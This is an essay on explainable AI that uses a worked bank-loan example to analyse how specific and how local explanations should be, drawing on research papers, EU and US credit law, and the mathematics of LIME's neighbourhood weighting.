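# How specific and how local an AI explanation should be

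## What specificity and locality mean

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people usable information about why an AI model behaves as it does. It is needed because many models, especially neural networks, turn inputs into outputs through calculations too long for anyone to follow. Here, an explanation is information that makes a model's behaviour understandable or predictable to a person. Whoever writes one has to decide on its specificity, which is how much detail it gives, and its locality, which is how many cases it should hold for. The two can vary separately, as a small invented example will show, although detailed explanations usually concern a single case and broad ones are usually vague.

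Ana applies to a bank for a loan. Her income is 26,000 a year, her debts take 45% of it, and she has held her job for four years. The bank's model checks whether an applicant's income is low (below 30,000), whether their debts are high (above 40% of income), and whether their job is new (held for under one year). It rejects anyone who meets at least two of these conditions. Ana has a low income and high debts, so the model rejects her application.

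The bank could explain the refusal in any of these ways, and all four would be true:

| | Specific | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** (Ana) | "Your income is 26,000 and our line is 30,000. Your debts take 45% of your income and our line is 40%." | "Your finances were too weak." |
| **Global** (every applicant) | "We refuse anyone with at least two of these: income below 30,000, debts above 40% of income, under a year in the job." | "We look mainly at ability to repay." |

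Suppose Ana wants to apply again. "Your finances were too weak" gives her a rough idea of the problem but no target. If she has her figures and the two lines, she would sensibly try to clear both. An income of 30,000 would do it, because her debt payments of 11,700 a year would then be 39% of her income. From the two-of-three rule, she could work out that clearing one line is enough. If her debt payments stay the same, they fall to 40% of her income once she earns 29,250, and the model would accept her even though it still counts that income as low. Nobody could work this out from her figures and the two lines alone. But the rule printed in a leaflet does not show which conditions applied to her, so she has to check it against her own numbers.

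### The basic terms

Specificity is how concrete and detailed an explanation's content is. Its opposite is abstraction, or vagueness. There is no scale for measuring it. *Fanoos* (2020), a paper about explaining learned systems at several resolutions, asks whether a chair is more or less abstract than the collection of atoms that make it up, and leaves open whether any one notion of abstractness applies everywhere. For most practical purposes, we can call one statement more specific than another if it entails the other but not the reverse. "Her income is 26,000" is more specific than "her income is below 30,000" by this test. The test only works between statements about the same cases. A claim about all applicants entails the same claim about Ana, but it covers more people without being more detailed. Where neither statement entails the other, there may be no answer as to which is more specific.

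An explanation is local to the extent that its author means it to hold for only a narrow set of cases. The opposite of local is global. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a model globally interpretable if a person can follow all the reasoning behind every possible outcome, and locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for "a specific decision". (Here "specific" means "single", which is one way the vocabulary gets confusing.) *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a template for documenting explanation methods, adds a level in between, the cohort, which is a subgroup of the data or a part of the space in which the model makes its decisions. Ana's bank could offer a cohort explanation too: "We refuse everyone with an income below 30,000 and debts above 40% of it, however long they have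 been in their job." This explanation is true, gives exact thresholds, and applies to other people besides Ana, though not to everyone.

The region of an explanation is the set of inputs for which its author means it to hold. It can be one case, all cases or anything in between. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the term "scope" for much the same idea, defining it as the conditions in which an explanation is valid with a given precision. Precision and scope belong together because a claim of accuracy means little without the cases it covers. Ordinary wording tends not to specify the region. The letter with Ana's figures might hold for Ana on the day she applied, for anybody with identical figures, or for everyone on the wrong side of both lines. To deal with this, Sokol and Flach list a property they call "contextfullness", which means that an explanation should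 come with the conditions necessary for it to hold, so that the reader knows how far to generalize it.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does within its region. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on case *x*, *g*(*x*) for the output a reader would infer from the explanation, and *R* for the region. For a model that sorts cases into classes, a natural measure is

fidelity of *g* on *R* = the share of cases *x* in *R* for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

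Guidotti and colleagues measure fidelity with the usual accuracy scores, treating the black box's output as the right answer. An explanation can therefore have perfect fidelity to a bad model. Even if the bank's 40% line is foolish, the two-of-three rule still describes perfectly what the model does. An abstract explanation such as "We look mainly at ability to repay" gives no definite *g*(*x*) for most applicants, so it is hard to score and hard to prove wrong.

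Two related measures, coverage and precision, suit if-then explanations. Coverage is the share of cases to which the explanation applies. Precision is the share of those cases in which the model does what the explanation implies. The cohort explanation above has a precision of 100%, since anyone with a low income and high debts already meets two conditions.

Complexity is how much a reader must take in. Researchers mostly approximate it by size. Guidotti and colleagues list the depth of a decision tree, the number of rules and the number of joined conditions as common stand-ins.

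A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either globally or within a region. Ana's bank doesn't need one, because its model is already readable. The model is an m-of-n rule, which fires when at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. But suppose the bank replaced the rule with a neural network. It could then fit a short rule or a small tree to the network's decisions on many applicants, which would be a global surrogate. If it used only applicants resembling Ana, the surrogate would be local. The bank would then need to check the surrogate's fidelity, since a surrogate can disagree with the network it imitates. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, point out that a global surrogate is trained to give the same predictions as the black box, without regard to the black box's internal reasoning. The bank's surrogate might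 therefore match every decision the network makes but reach those decisions differently.

### What specificity is not

Specificity is most likely to be confused with complexity. A letter that attributes Ana's refusal to her finances, her circumstances, her record, her prospects, her profile and general lending conditions gives six reasons but no detail about any of them. "Your income is 26,000 and our minimum is 30,000" gives one exact reason.

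Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, separated complexity from specificity in their experiments on targeted advertising and loan decisions. They measured complexity by the number of features in an explanation, three or six, which they admit is a convenient proxy and not the only possible measure. Specificity depended on the level of the features. In the advertising case, a low-level feature is an individual website that the person visited, and a high-level feature is a category of websites, such as "Marketing" or "Data Science". An explanation with six categories is therefore more complex and less specific than one with three websites. In practice the two affect each other, which is a reason to measure them separately. Grouping many websites under one heading shortens a list, and spelling out "finances"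 as two figures and two lines lengthens a letter.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) scores conciseness and specificity separately, but defines specificity in a way that ties it to locality. In the study, four models that take both images and text classified a picture after seeing a few labelled examples. The prompts called for increasingly formal explanations, from none at all to axioms in a formal logic. Another language model, which did not see the labelled examples, then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Conciseness meant giving only necessary information without redundancy, and specificity meant relying on "precise, non-generic details of the sample", where the sample is the single picture being classified. One prompt asked for if-then rules drawn from the labelled examples. Such a rule describes a whole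 class of images, and it can be exact in every term without referring to any detail of the picture being classified. On this definition, the bank's two-of-three rule would look less specific than Ana's own figures, although both give exact lines.

The word has three further uses that have nothing to do with the amount of detail.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by "explanation scope", which is local or global, and by "model specificity", which is how far a method depends on access to the model's internals. It classes circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the components of a network, as global and model-specific. It classes counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have changed the output, as local and model-agnostic, since they need only inputs and outputs. These categories don't determine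 how detailed the resulting text will be. A method that works on only one kind of network can still produce a sentence as general as "your finances were too weak".

In medicine and statistics, the specificity of a test is its true-negative rate, the share of people without the disease who test negative. For the bank, it would be the share of applicants able to repay whom the model does not flag as bad risks. This measures the model's performance and does not depend on whether anyone explains its decisions.

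Philosophers who write about causes use "specific" in their own sense, to describe a cause that fits its effect closely. For example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was scarlet" is too narrow, since the bird would have pecked at crimson as well. "Because the card was stimulating" is too loose if "stimulating" also covers food and a tickle on the chin. "Because the card was red" fits. In this sense an explanation can be both abstract and specific, because "red" is more abstract than "scarlet" and still leaves out everything irrelevant to the case. Ana's income of exactly 26,000 is like the scarlet of the card. The model's decision depended on her income being below 30,000, so a letter that gave her exact income but left out the 30,000 threshold would have more detail and explain less.

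### Where the two dimensions sit in the literature

Locality came into the field from machine learning, and specificity came from marketing. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, required an explanation to correspond to how the model behaves in the vicinity of the case being explained. The paper also addressed detail, by letting an explanation use different variables from the model's own features when readers couldn't understand those features. But it treated this as part of being interpretable and didn't give detail its own scale. Ramon and colleagues brought specificity over from marketing as a named attribute with a low and a high setting. They drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how people represent the same thing either in abstract, general terms or in concrete detail.

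Published lists of desiderata, the properties that a good explanation should have, reflect this history. Sokol and Flach arrange theirs under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. Locality has its own entry among the functional requirements. It also appears among the usability requirements as completeness, which is how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it. One measure of completeness, which they call a support set, is the fraction of all instances that the explanation covers. Specificity has no entry, though they remark that a system might adjust the "granularity" of an explanation, for example when it explains a diagnosis to doctors rather than patients. Their entry on complexity recommends explaining a diagnosis through observable symptoms rather than the underlying biological processes, which looks more like a change in the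 kind of detail than in the amount. The amount of detail comes under parsimony, the demand to fill the most gaps with the fewest arguments.

The list that later authors build on comes from Nauta and colleagues. They reviewed 361 papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and drew from the conceptual literature twelve properties whose names all begin with "Co":

- for the content of an explanation, correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity
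- for its presentation, compactness, composition and confidence
- for its user, context, coherence and controllability

The twelve properties don't include whether an explanation is local or global. That distinction appears in the paper's classification of the problems that methods solve, where explaining a whole model and explaining one outcome are different tasks. Several of the properties do concern detail. Completeness calls for "the whole truth", compactness for a small explanation, and covariate complexity for features that people can understand, while composition includes the use of higher-level information. Replacing Ana's figures with "weak finances" makes the explanation more compact but less complete. Someone scoring all twelve properties would count this one change several times, as a gain on some properties and a loss on others.

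In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues drew on European law to extend the list to seventeen. One of their five additions is Coverage, which here means the choice between a local and a global explanation, not a share of cases. The other four are Computations (the computing resources needed), Consilience (using several explanation methods together), Constancy (storable formats) and Counterability (a process for objections). In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (2025), Krutský, Němeček and colleagues reduced the seventeen to six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. They left out Coverage, which they considered an important distinction but "a property parallel to our framework".

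That seems right. Other things being equal, a more faithful or more robust explanation is better, but a more local one is not. Somebody has to choose how local an explanation should be. The same is true of specificity, but the shorter list still obscures that choice. Krutský and colleagues count completeness towards faithfulness and compactness towards intuitiveness, so adding detail can look like a gain in faithfulness and a loss in intuitiveness.

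The most recent attempt to organize these desiderata is a taxonomy from May 2026, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026). It classifies each desideratum by its target (what it constrains, such as the AI system, the explanation or an institution), its functional role (what it is for, such as knowledge, action or protection) and its mode of justification (whether it rests on measurable fact, usefulness, ethical value or a higher-order norm such as legal compliance). Its vocabulary of several dozen terms doesn't include locality or specificity, but it does include the related terms complexity, contextualization, generalization (explaining new data points) and sufficiency (enough information to act on). Complexity is its example of a desideratum with an instrumental justification, one that people value as a means to an end. Specificity and locality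 have the same kind of justification, because neither end of either scale is good in itself.

Exact detail has drawbacks even when the reader can absorb it. Sokol and Flach warn that explanations with precise thresholds reveal how the model works and help people game it. An applicant who knows that the debt limit is 40% can arrange to be at 39% for a week. As a partial defence, they suggest fuzzy thresholds or a direction of change such as "slightly more". An explanation of the model itself also reveals more than one that covers only how the model behaves near a single case. But the vaguest local explanation gives Ana nothing to check or dispute. If the bank had typed in 26,000 where her payslip gave 36,000, she could find the mistake from the letter with the figures but not from the one about weak finances.

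The most specific and most global explanation, in the far corner of the table, is the model itself. Nauta and colleagues also describe this extreme, as an explanation that discloses every operation and parameter in the system. Such an explanation takes one sentence for Ana's bank. For a network with billions of parameters, it would be just as complete, but no one could read it.

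## Deciding what the explanation is for

Before choosing how local or specific to be, whoever writes an explanation should note who is asking, what they are asking, and what they will do with the answer. One line is enough, such as "Ana, refused today, asks what she would have to change, and will apply again in spring." Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, compare an applicant who wants to understand a refusal and reverse it next time with a data scientist debugging the model behind it. They conclude that the two need fundamentally different explanations.

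The question someone asks partly determines how local the explanation should be. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used a table by Liao and Varshney, which matches questions to explanation methods, to choose the methods for a study of a refused loan. "How?" calls for a global explanation, "Why?" for a local one, and "Why not?" for a contrastive one, which compares the case with a similar one that the model decided differently. But the question doesn't determine how detailed the explanation should be. Ana and her loan officer can both ask why the model refused her, and they need different details because she is going to change her finances and he is going to approve or reverse a decision.

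### Four people with questions about one model

| Who asks | What they ask | What they will do | Locality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | What would have to change? | Apply again | Her case and the changes open to her | Exact targets |
| Loan officer | Why this refusal? | Accept it or override it | Her case | The conditions she met, and by how much |
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong? | Repair it | All cases, then groups, then single failures | Everything, down to the code |
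| Regulator | Does it disadvantage some group? | Clear it or order a change | All applicants, compared by group | The exact rule and the refusal rates |

Ana needs targets, and under the two-of-three rule she only has to clear one line. Her debt payments would come down to the 40% line if she earned 29,250, or if she stayed on 26,000 and cut the payments by 1,300 a year, to 10,400. The bank doesn't know which is easier for her, so it should give her both targets.

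The letter should also warn Ana about changing jobs. Suppose she raises her income to 29,250 by moving to a new employer. Her debts no longer count as high, but her income is still below 30,000 and she has now been in her job for less than a year, so the model refuses her again. A letter that is accurate about her current situation can therefore mislead her about what will happen when she reapplies. For this purpose, the region the explanation covers has to include the changes she might realistically make, so the letter needs the condition "provided you have been in your job for at least a year."

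The loan officer probably knows the two-of-three rule already, because he works with it every day, so repeating it on each file would waste his time. He needs to know which conditions Ana met and how far she was over each line, so he can compare them with facts the model didn't have. He may know, for example, that she is about to finish paying off a car, which will cut her debt payments by 2,400 a year to 9,300, or about 36% of her income. That would be a reason to override. If the only explanation were "weak finances", he would have nothing to compare that fact with.

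A developer looking for errors has to start with many cases. Suppose the application form fills in a missing start date with today's date, so that everyone who leaves the field blank counts as new in their job. Ana filled hers in, and her letter is correct in every detail. The developer can find the fault only by looking across many refusals and noticing how many involve a new job and a blank field. The developer then needs a step-by-step trace of a single failed case. The length of the trace matters less than the length of Ana's letter, since the developer has the training and time to read it.

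The regulator wants to know how the rule affects different groups. Suppose the new-job condition disadvantages women returning to work after having children the most. Ana has been in her job for four years, so even an exact explanation of her refusal won't mention this condition. The regulator needs the whole rule with its thresholds, and the refusal rates it produces for each group. "We look mainly at ability to repay" is also a global explanation, but it is too vague to be useful to the regulator.

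### What an explanation is worth to its listener

A long-standing example in philosophy has the same structure. After a fatal road accident, a physician gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) argues that all four describe parts of one causal story, and that which part is worth mentioning depends on what the listener has to decide. This is a simpler diagnosis than concluding, as some have, that explanation has no common core. The speaker's profession is only a clue to what the listener has to decide. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the injuries would not help. The job titles in the table above are also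 only clues, since a loan officer preparing for a discrimination audit needs the same explanation as a regulator.

On this account, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener act. Write *w* for the actual situation, *a* for an action the listener might take, and *R*(*a*, *w*) for how well that action turns out. Let π(*a* | *m*) be the probability that the listener takes action *a* after hearing explanation *m*, and π(*a*) the probability without it. Then

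goodness of *m* = Σ π(*a* | *m*) *R*(*a*, *w*) − Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*, *w*),

where both sums run over all the available actions. The first sum is the listener's expected result with the explanation, and the second is the expected result without it. A negative score means that silence would have been better.

The account also has to explain how a listener gets from words to beliefs. Harding and colleagues use a standard model of conversation for this. They start with a literal listener, who only rules out every situation in which the message would be false. They then add a speaker, who picks the message that would lead this literal listener to the best action. The real listener reasons about why the speaker chose that message over the others, and so also learns from what the speaker left out.

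The purpose of an explanation affects how long it should be. Suppose Bob comes home to find his milk nearly gone. He knows that one or both of his roommates, Charlie and Dana, drank it, and he asks a neutral fourth roommate why it's nearly gone. In fact, both drank it. Bob wants to confront whoever is responsible. Harding and colleagues give him 1 point for confronting exactly the right people, −1 for confronting only an innocent roommate, and 0 for confronting one when both are guilty or both when only one is.

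Suppose Bob considers the three possibilities equally likely and always takes the action with the best expected result. If he hears nothing, he confronts both, which has an expected score of 1/3, compared with 0 for confronting only one of them. Both did take some, so he earns 1. If he hears "Charlie took some", he assumes his informant would have mentioned Dana if she had taken some too, so he confronts only Charlie and earns 0. The goodness of this short, true explanation is 0 − 1 = −1, so it leaves him worse off than no explanation. Hearing "Charlie and Dana both took some" earns him 1, so that explanation has a goodness of 1 − 1 = 0.

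That last figure looks odd. Bob now knows something he had only guessed, but the formula assigns no value to this because he would have done the right thing anyway. Harding and colleagues allow the listener's "decision" to be very abstract, so the score can include the value of knowing. But then the score depends heavily on how the analyst describes the decision.

The opposing view is that good explanations are minimal. Under Halpern and Pearl's well-known formal definition from 2005, if part of an explanation is already a cause by itself, the rest must be removed. The milk case counts against minimality as a general rule, but people often do prefer the shorter of two explanations. The communication-first account explains this preference by including the effort of producing and understanding each message. The speaker weighs that effort against what the message adds, and sometimes the extra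 words add nothing.

In another of the paper's examples, a thatched house has burned down in a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby under thatch, is deciding whether to replace his roof. He doesn't know whether fires like this need thatch, drought, both together, or either one. In fact they need both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of his four possibilities, so they are equally informative, but only the thatch matters for his decision. Naming both causes would be no more useful to him than naming the thatch, and it would take longer. Prior knowledge can also make a partial explanation nearly sufficient. If everyone knows that Dana usually takes Bob's food, "Charlie took some" is nearly enough, because Bob already assumes that Dana did too.

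So an explanation can leave out whatever wouldn't change what the listener does. The same test applies to Ana's letter. "Your income was too low" is true, and acting on it would get her the loan. But she might well infer that her debts were acceptable, and spend a year looking for another 3,250 of income when paying 1,300 less on her debts would have worked. The letter should therefore mention her debts too. Saying that she passed the job condition would be useful only if she might change jobs.

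Often the bank won't know how its readers plan to use an explanation. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose the manipulation game as a stand-in for the reader's actual purpose. The listener picks one factor to change, and the score is the probability that changing it would alter the outcome, given the circumstances that might arise. Suppose a fire requires both a thatched roof and a drought. Changing the roof makes a difference only during droughts, so it scores the probability of a drought. Changing the weather scores the probability of a thatched roof. If droughts are more common than thatch, the speaker should therefore mention the thatch. If either cause were enough alone, the speaker should instead mention the drought. This agrees with experiments in which people cite the unusual cause when both are necessary and the usual one when either is enough. A bank writing one standard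 letter for thousands of applicants could use the same reasoning to decide which factors to put first.

I find the account persuasive as a guide to what to include, but it has two gaps that matter for AI.

The formula measures only the listener's results, so a false explanation that happened to prompt the right action could score well. Fidelity has to be checked separately. The account also assumes a perfectly cooperative speaker, but a bank may want to protect a trade secret, prevent gaming or avoid a lawsuit. This is one reason legislators don't let the bank alone decide what goes in Ana's letter.

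### What the law requires

The fullest official statement in Europe comes from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing. An expert appointed by a Viennese court wanted her to have the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

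The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how it used them.

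The judgment thus calls for local content together with some account of the general procedure. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't concise and intelligible enough, but the complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The letter with the two targets does this for Ana. The two-of-three rule might also be acceptable, since the Court objects to formulas that people can't follow, and Ana's rule fits in a sentence.

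The Court reasoned from purpose, much as Harding and colleagues do. It said that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. It also said that a company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude such cases from the right as a rule.

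The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a further right when a decision about them is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so this right could help Ana even if a loan officer had the final say. The main elements of the decision about her are local content, while the system's role is a fact about the bank's procedure. The article doesn't require thresholds, a formula or a description of the whole model.

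On the wording of the EU AI Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The Act originally set its starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the timetable. The Act's *Article 113* now delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as Ana's. The law firm COBALT lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the delayed sections, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A bank could still argue that the right has no practical force yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those delayed.

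In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to credit refusals whether or not an algorithm was involved. A lender's statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal. The regulation expressly bars lenders from saying only that the applicant didn't meet their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The explanation must also be local, because the reasons must be the ones that counted against this applicant.

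"Specific" is a modest standard here, however. According to the official commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Ana's bank could comply by naming her income and her debts without giving any figures. She would know where to look for a mistake, but not what figures to aim for in her next application.

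The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the rule to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to yield them. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest reason on a sample form isn't enough if that reason doesn't reflect what the model used. The circulars interpret the regulation and create no new duties, so a lender that uses an algorithm would owe specific reasons even without them.

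### What legal experts found missing

State and colleagues asked legal experts who know the GDPR whether standard explanation methods meet its requirements. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts played the internal legal consultant of a bank that used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict credit risk from German data. The bank refused applicants whose risk score was too high.

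Each expert saw three kinds of explanation for two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had classed wrongly. Everyone saw a global chart made with SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a contribution to the model's output. The researchers then drew two of three local explanations at random:

- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- examples of changed applications that the model would have accepted, made with a method called DiCE
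- a pair of rules made with a method called LORE, one giving the grounds for the refusal and the other a way to reverse it

The experts found the global chart the least helpful. They said it lacked "any information pertaining to the individual", such as the factors that applied to the customer's case and how much weight each had. One expert could not see how to build a coherent argument for someone's creditworthiness from the chart alone. The local explanations did better, but experts wanted more information about the single features behind the SHAP chart. With the LORE rules, they couldn't tell how changes other than the suggested one would affect the result. Ana would have the same problem if she changed jobs. A small majority thought the DiCE examples would help a customer contest the decision, but most found them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. These judgments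 did not differ noticeably between cases where the model had been right about the customer and cases where it had been wrong.

In the questionnaire, the experts preferred local explanations to global ones. In the interviews, two of them favoured a combination, and one wanted the global part first. A combination fits the Court's requirement to explain both mechanism and result, but these findings are weak evidence about locality. Nine people answered, and only four of them saw the LORE rules. The global explanation was also a chart with a short text beside it, and some experts found the charts confusing and wanted plain writing instead, so a one-sentence global rule might have done better. The experts were guessing when they called something too hard for an average customer, so experiments with lay users are also needed.

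The most useful finding is that two of the interviewed experts argued strongly for a justification, meaning an account of why the decision was legitimate as well as how the model reached it. None of the methods tried to provide one. Ana's figures and the bank's lines show that her debts were above 40% of her income, but not that 40% is a reasonable limit, which she may need to dispute. More detail about the model won't settle that question, however local or global the explanation is, because the answer depends on the bank's reasons for adopting the rule.

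## Choosing the cases an explanation covers

The explanation in Ana's letter had to hold both for her position on the day of the refusal and for the changes she might make before reapplying. Her bank can work out by hand which cases the explanation covers because its rule has only three conditions. If a neural network made the decisions, the bank would have to test the network with made-up applications, and the cases covered would depend on which applications the bank made up and how much weight it gave each one.

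### How LIME sets the region

LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced, does this for one case at a time. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. Suppose a classifier has decided that a message is about atheism, and someone wants to know which words led to that. LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
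2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the output.
3. It weights each copy by how close it is to the original message.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using at most *K* words, to predict the classifier's output from the words that remain.

The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. A word with a large positive coefficient counts strongly towards "atheism", and a word with a negative one counts against it. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

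In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*),

where the sum runs over the altered copies. Here *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output on copy *z*, and *g*(*z*′) is the surrogate's prediction from *z*′, a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy kept. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For text, it is zero for up to *K* words and infinite for more. Searching every possible set of *K* words would take too long, so LIME picks the words with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients by least squares.

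The weight π(*z*) sets the region:

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

*D*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between the original case *x* and the copy *z*, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as an unaltered one, and a copy at distance 2σ counts less than 2% as much. The region therefore fades out gradually. The sampling isn't local, because LIME chooses at random how many words to keep. Many copies lose most of the message, and only the weights stop these distant copies from dominating the fit.

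In the original LIME paper's atheism example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. But LIME attributed the classifier's prediction for one post to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation of one prediction thus pointed to a fault in the whole model, but confirming the fault required a count across all the training posts.

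### One applicant, three regions

A small example shows how much the region matters. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score, where higher is better, that depends on a single feature *x*:

*f*(*x*) = *x*³ − 3*x*.

Applicants range from *x* = −3 to *x* = 3, and the one who wants an explanation is at *x* = 0. The score falls as *x* goes from −1 to 1 and rises everywhere else.

To explain her score, the bank fits a straight line by least squares to the scores between −*r* and *r*, counting every point in that interval equally. The slope of the line is

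∫ *x* *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ *x*² d*x* = −3 + 0.6*r*²,

with both integrals running from −*r* to *r*. The root-mean-square error, a typical size for the gap between the line and the true score, is about 0.15*r*³.

| Region | Slope | Typical error | Apparent effect of a higher *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −2.85 | 0.02 | Lowers the score |
| −1 to 1 | −2.4 | 0.15 | Lowers the score |
| −3 to 3 | +2.4 | 4.1 | Raises the score |

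The same feature counts against her in a small region and in her favour in a large one. In between, at *r* ≈ 2.24, the slope is zero, so the feature seems not to matter. LIME's gradual weights produce the same reversal. If the samples are spread evenly along the whole line, the slope is −3 + 1.5σ², which changes sign at a kernel width σ of about 1.41.

Both signs are correct. If the applicant can raise *x* by at most half a point, doing so will lower her score, and she needs the narrow line. But her score rises above its present level again once *x* passes 1.73, and it reaches about 8 at *x* = 2.5. If she can get that far, the narrow line would discourage her from a worthwhile change. So before choosing the region, the bank has to know how much she can raise *x*.

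The error column helps, but an average over the whole region can hide what happens near the applicant. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) separates the distribution of inputs used to fit a surrogate from the one used to evaluate it, and splits the evaluation region into parts *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ. The overall squared error is then

Σ (share of the evaluation cases in *A*ᵢ) × (mean squared error within *A*ᵢ).

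A small part of the region contributes little to this sum, even if the surrogate fits badly there. For the line fitted from −3 to 3, the stretch within 0.5 of the applicant makes up a sixth of the interval but contributes only about 2% of the total squared error. Yet the line's typical error in that stretch is 1.5, which is worse than the 0.8 from predicting a score of 0 for everybody. The paper therefore recommends checking the fit across the whole neighbourhood, within chosen parts of it and at the case itself. Checking only the case would miss the problem here, because the line and the true score agree at exactly *x* = 0 whichever region the bank chose.

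### Subgroups

The bank could also divide the applicants where the model's behaviour changes. If it splits the range at −1 and 1 and fits a line to each part, the slopes are +9.6, −2.4 and +9.6. The single slope of +2.4 was an average that described none of the three groups. With three lines, the typical error over all applicants drops from 4.1 to about 1.5.

*fmeffects* (2023), which describes a software package for measuring how changes in a feature affect predictions, calls explanations of this kind regional or semi-global. It warns that a wider explanation has to combine more local effects, which is a problem when those effects differ a lot. *VINE* (2019) treats a regional explanation as an exception to a global one. In the example above, the explanation would be "A higher *x* raises the score, unless *x* is between −1 and 1," which a loan officer could use for every applicant. *VINE*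 also argues against relying on local explanations alone, because nobody could realistically debug a model by reading LIME explanations for ten random records out of 100,000.

With many features, software has to find the groups. *Effector* (2024), a Python package, draws a curve of each feature's average effect and computes a heterogeneity score, which measures how much the effect varies between cases. It uses the score to choose between a single curve for the feature and separate curves for subgroups. To reduce disagreement between explanation methods, *GRANITE* (2026) divides the inputs into regions, for example with a decision tree, and recomputes each explanation using only reference cases from the same region.

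*Regional Explanations* (2026) scores each feature's importance for each case by how much worse the predictions get without it, groups cases with similar scores, and reports one set of scores per group. Cases in the same group need not have similar feature values. This may suit a developer looking for different kinds of behaviour, but it would be less useful to an applicant, who might not be able to tell from her own figures which group she is in.

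### Regions that are too small

The opposite danger is a region in which the decision never changes. Everyone whose income is within 1,000 of Ana's, whose debts are within two percentage points of hers and who has been in a job for about as long is also refused. A linear surrogate fitted only to those people would give every feature a coefficient of zero.

*s-LIME* (2022) reports this with real data. It ran LIME on one case from a wine dataset at three kernel widths, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes why LIME is prone to this on tabular data. LIME sorts each feature's values into bins, usually four, and records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the case. When the width is tiny, only samples that share every bin with the case have any real weight, so the surrogate is fitted without samples that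 differ from them.

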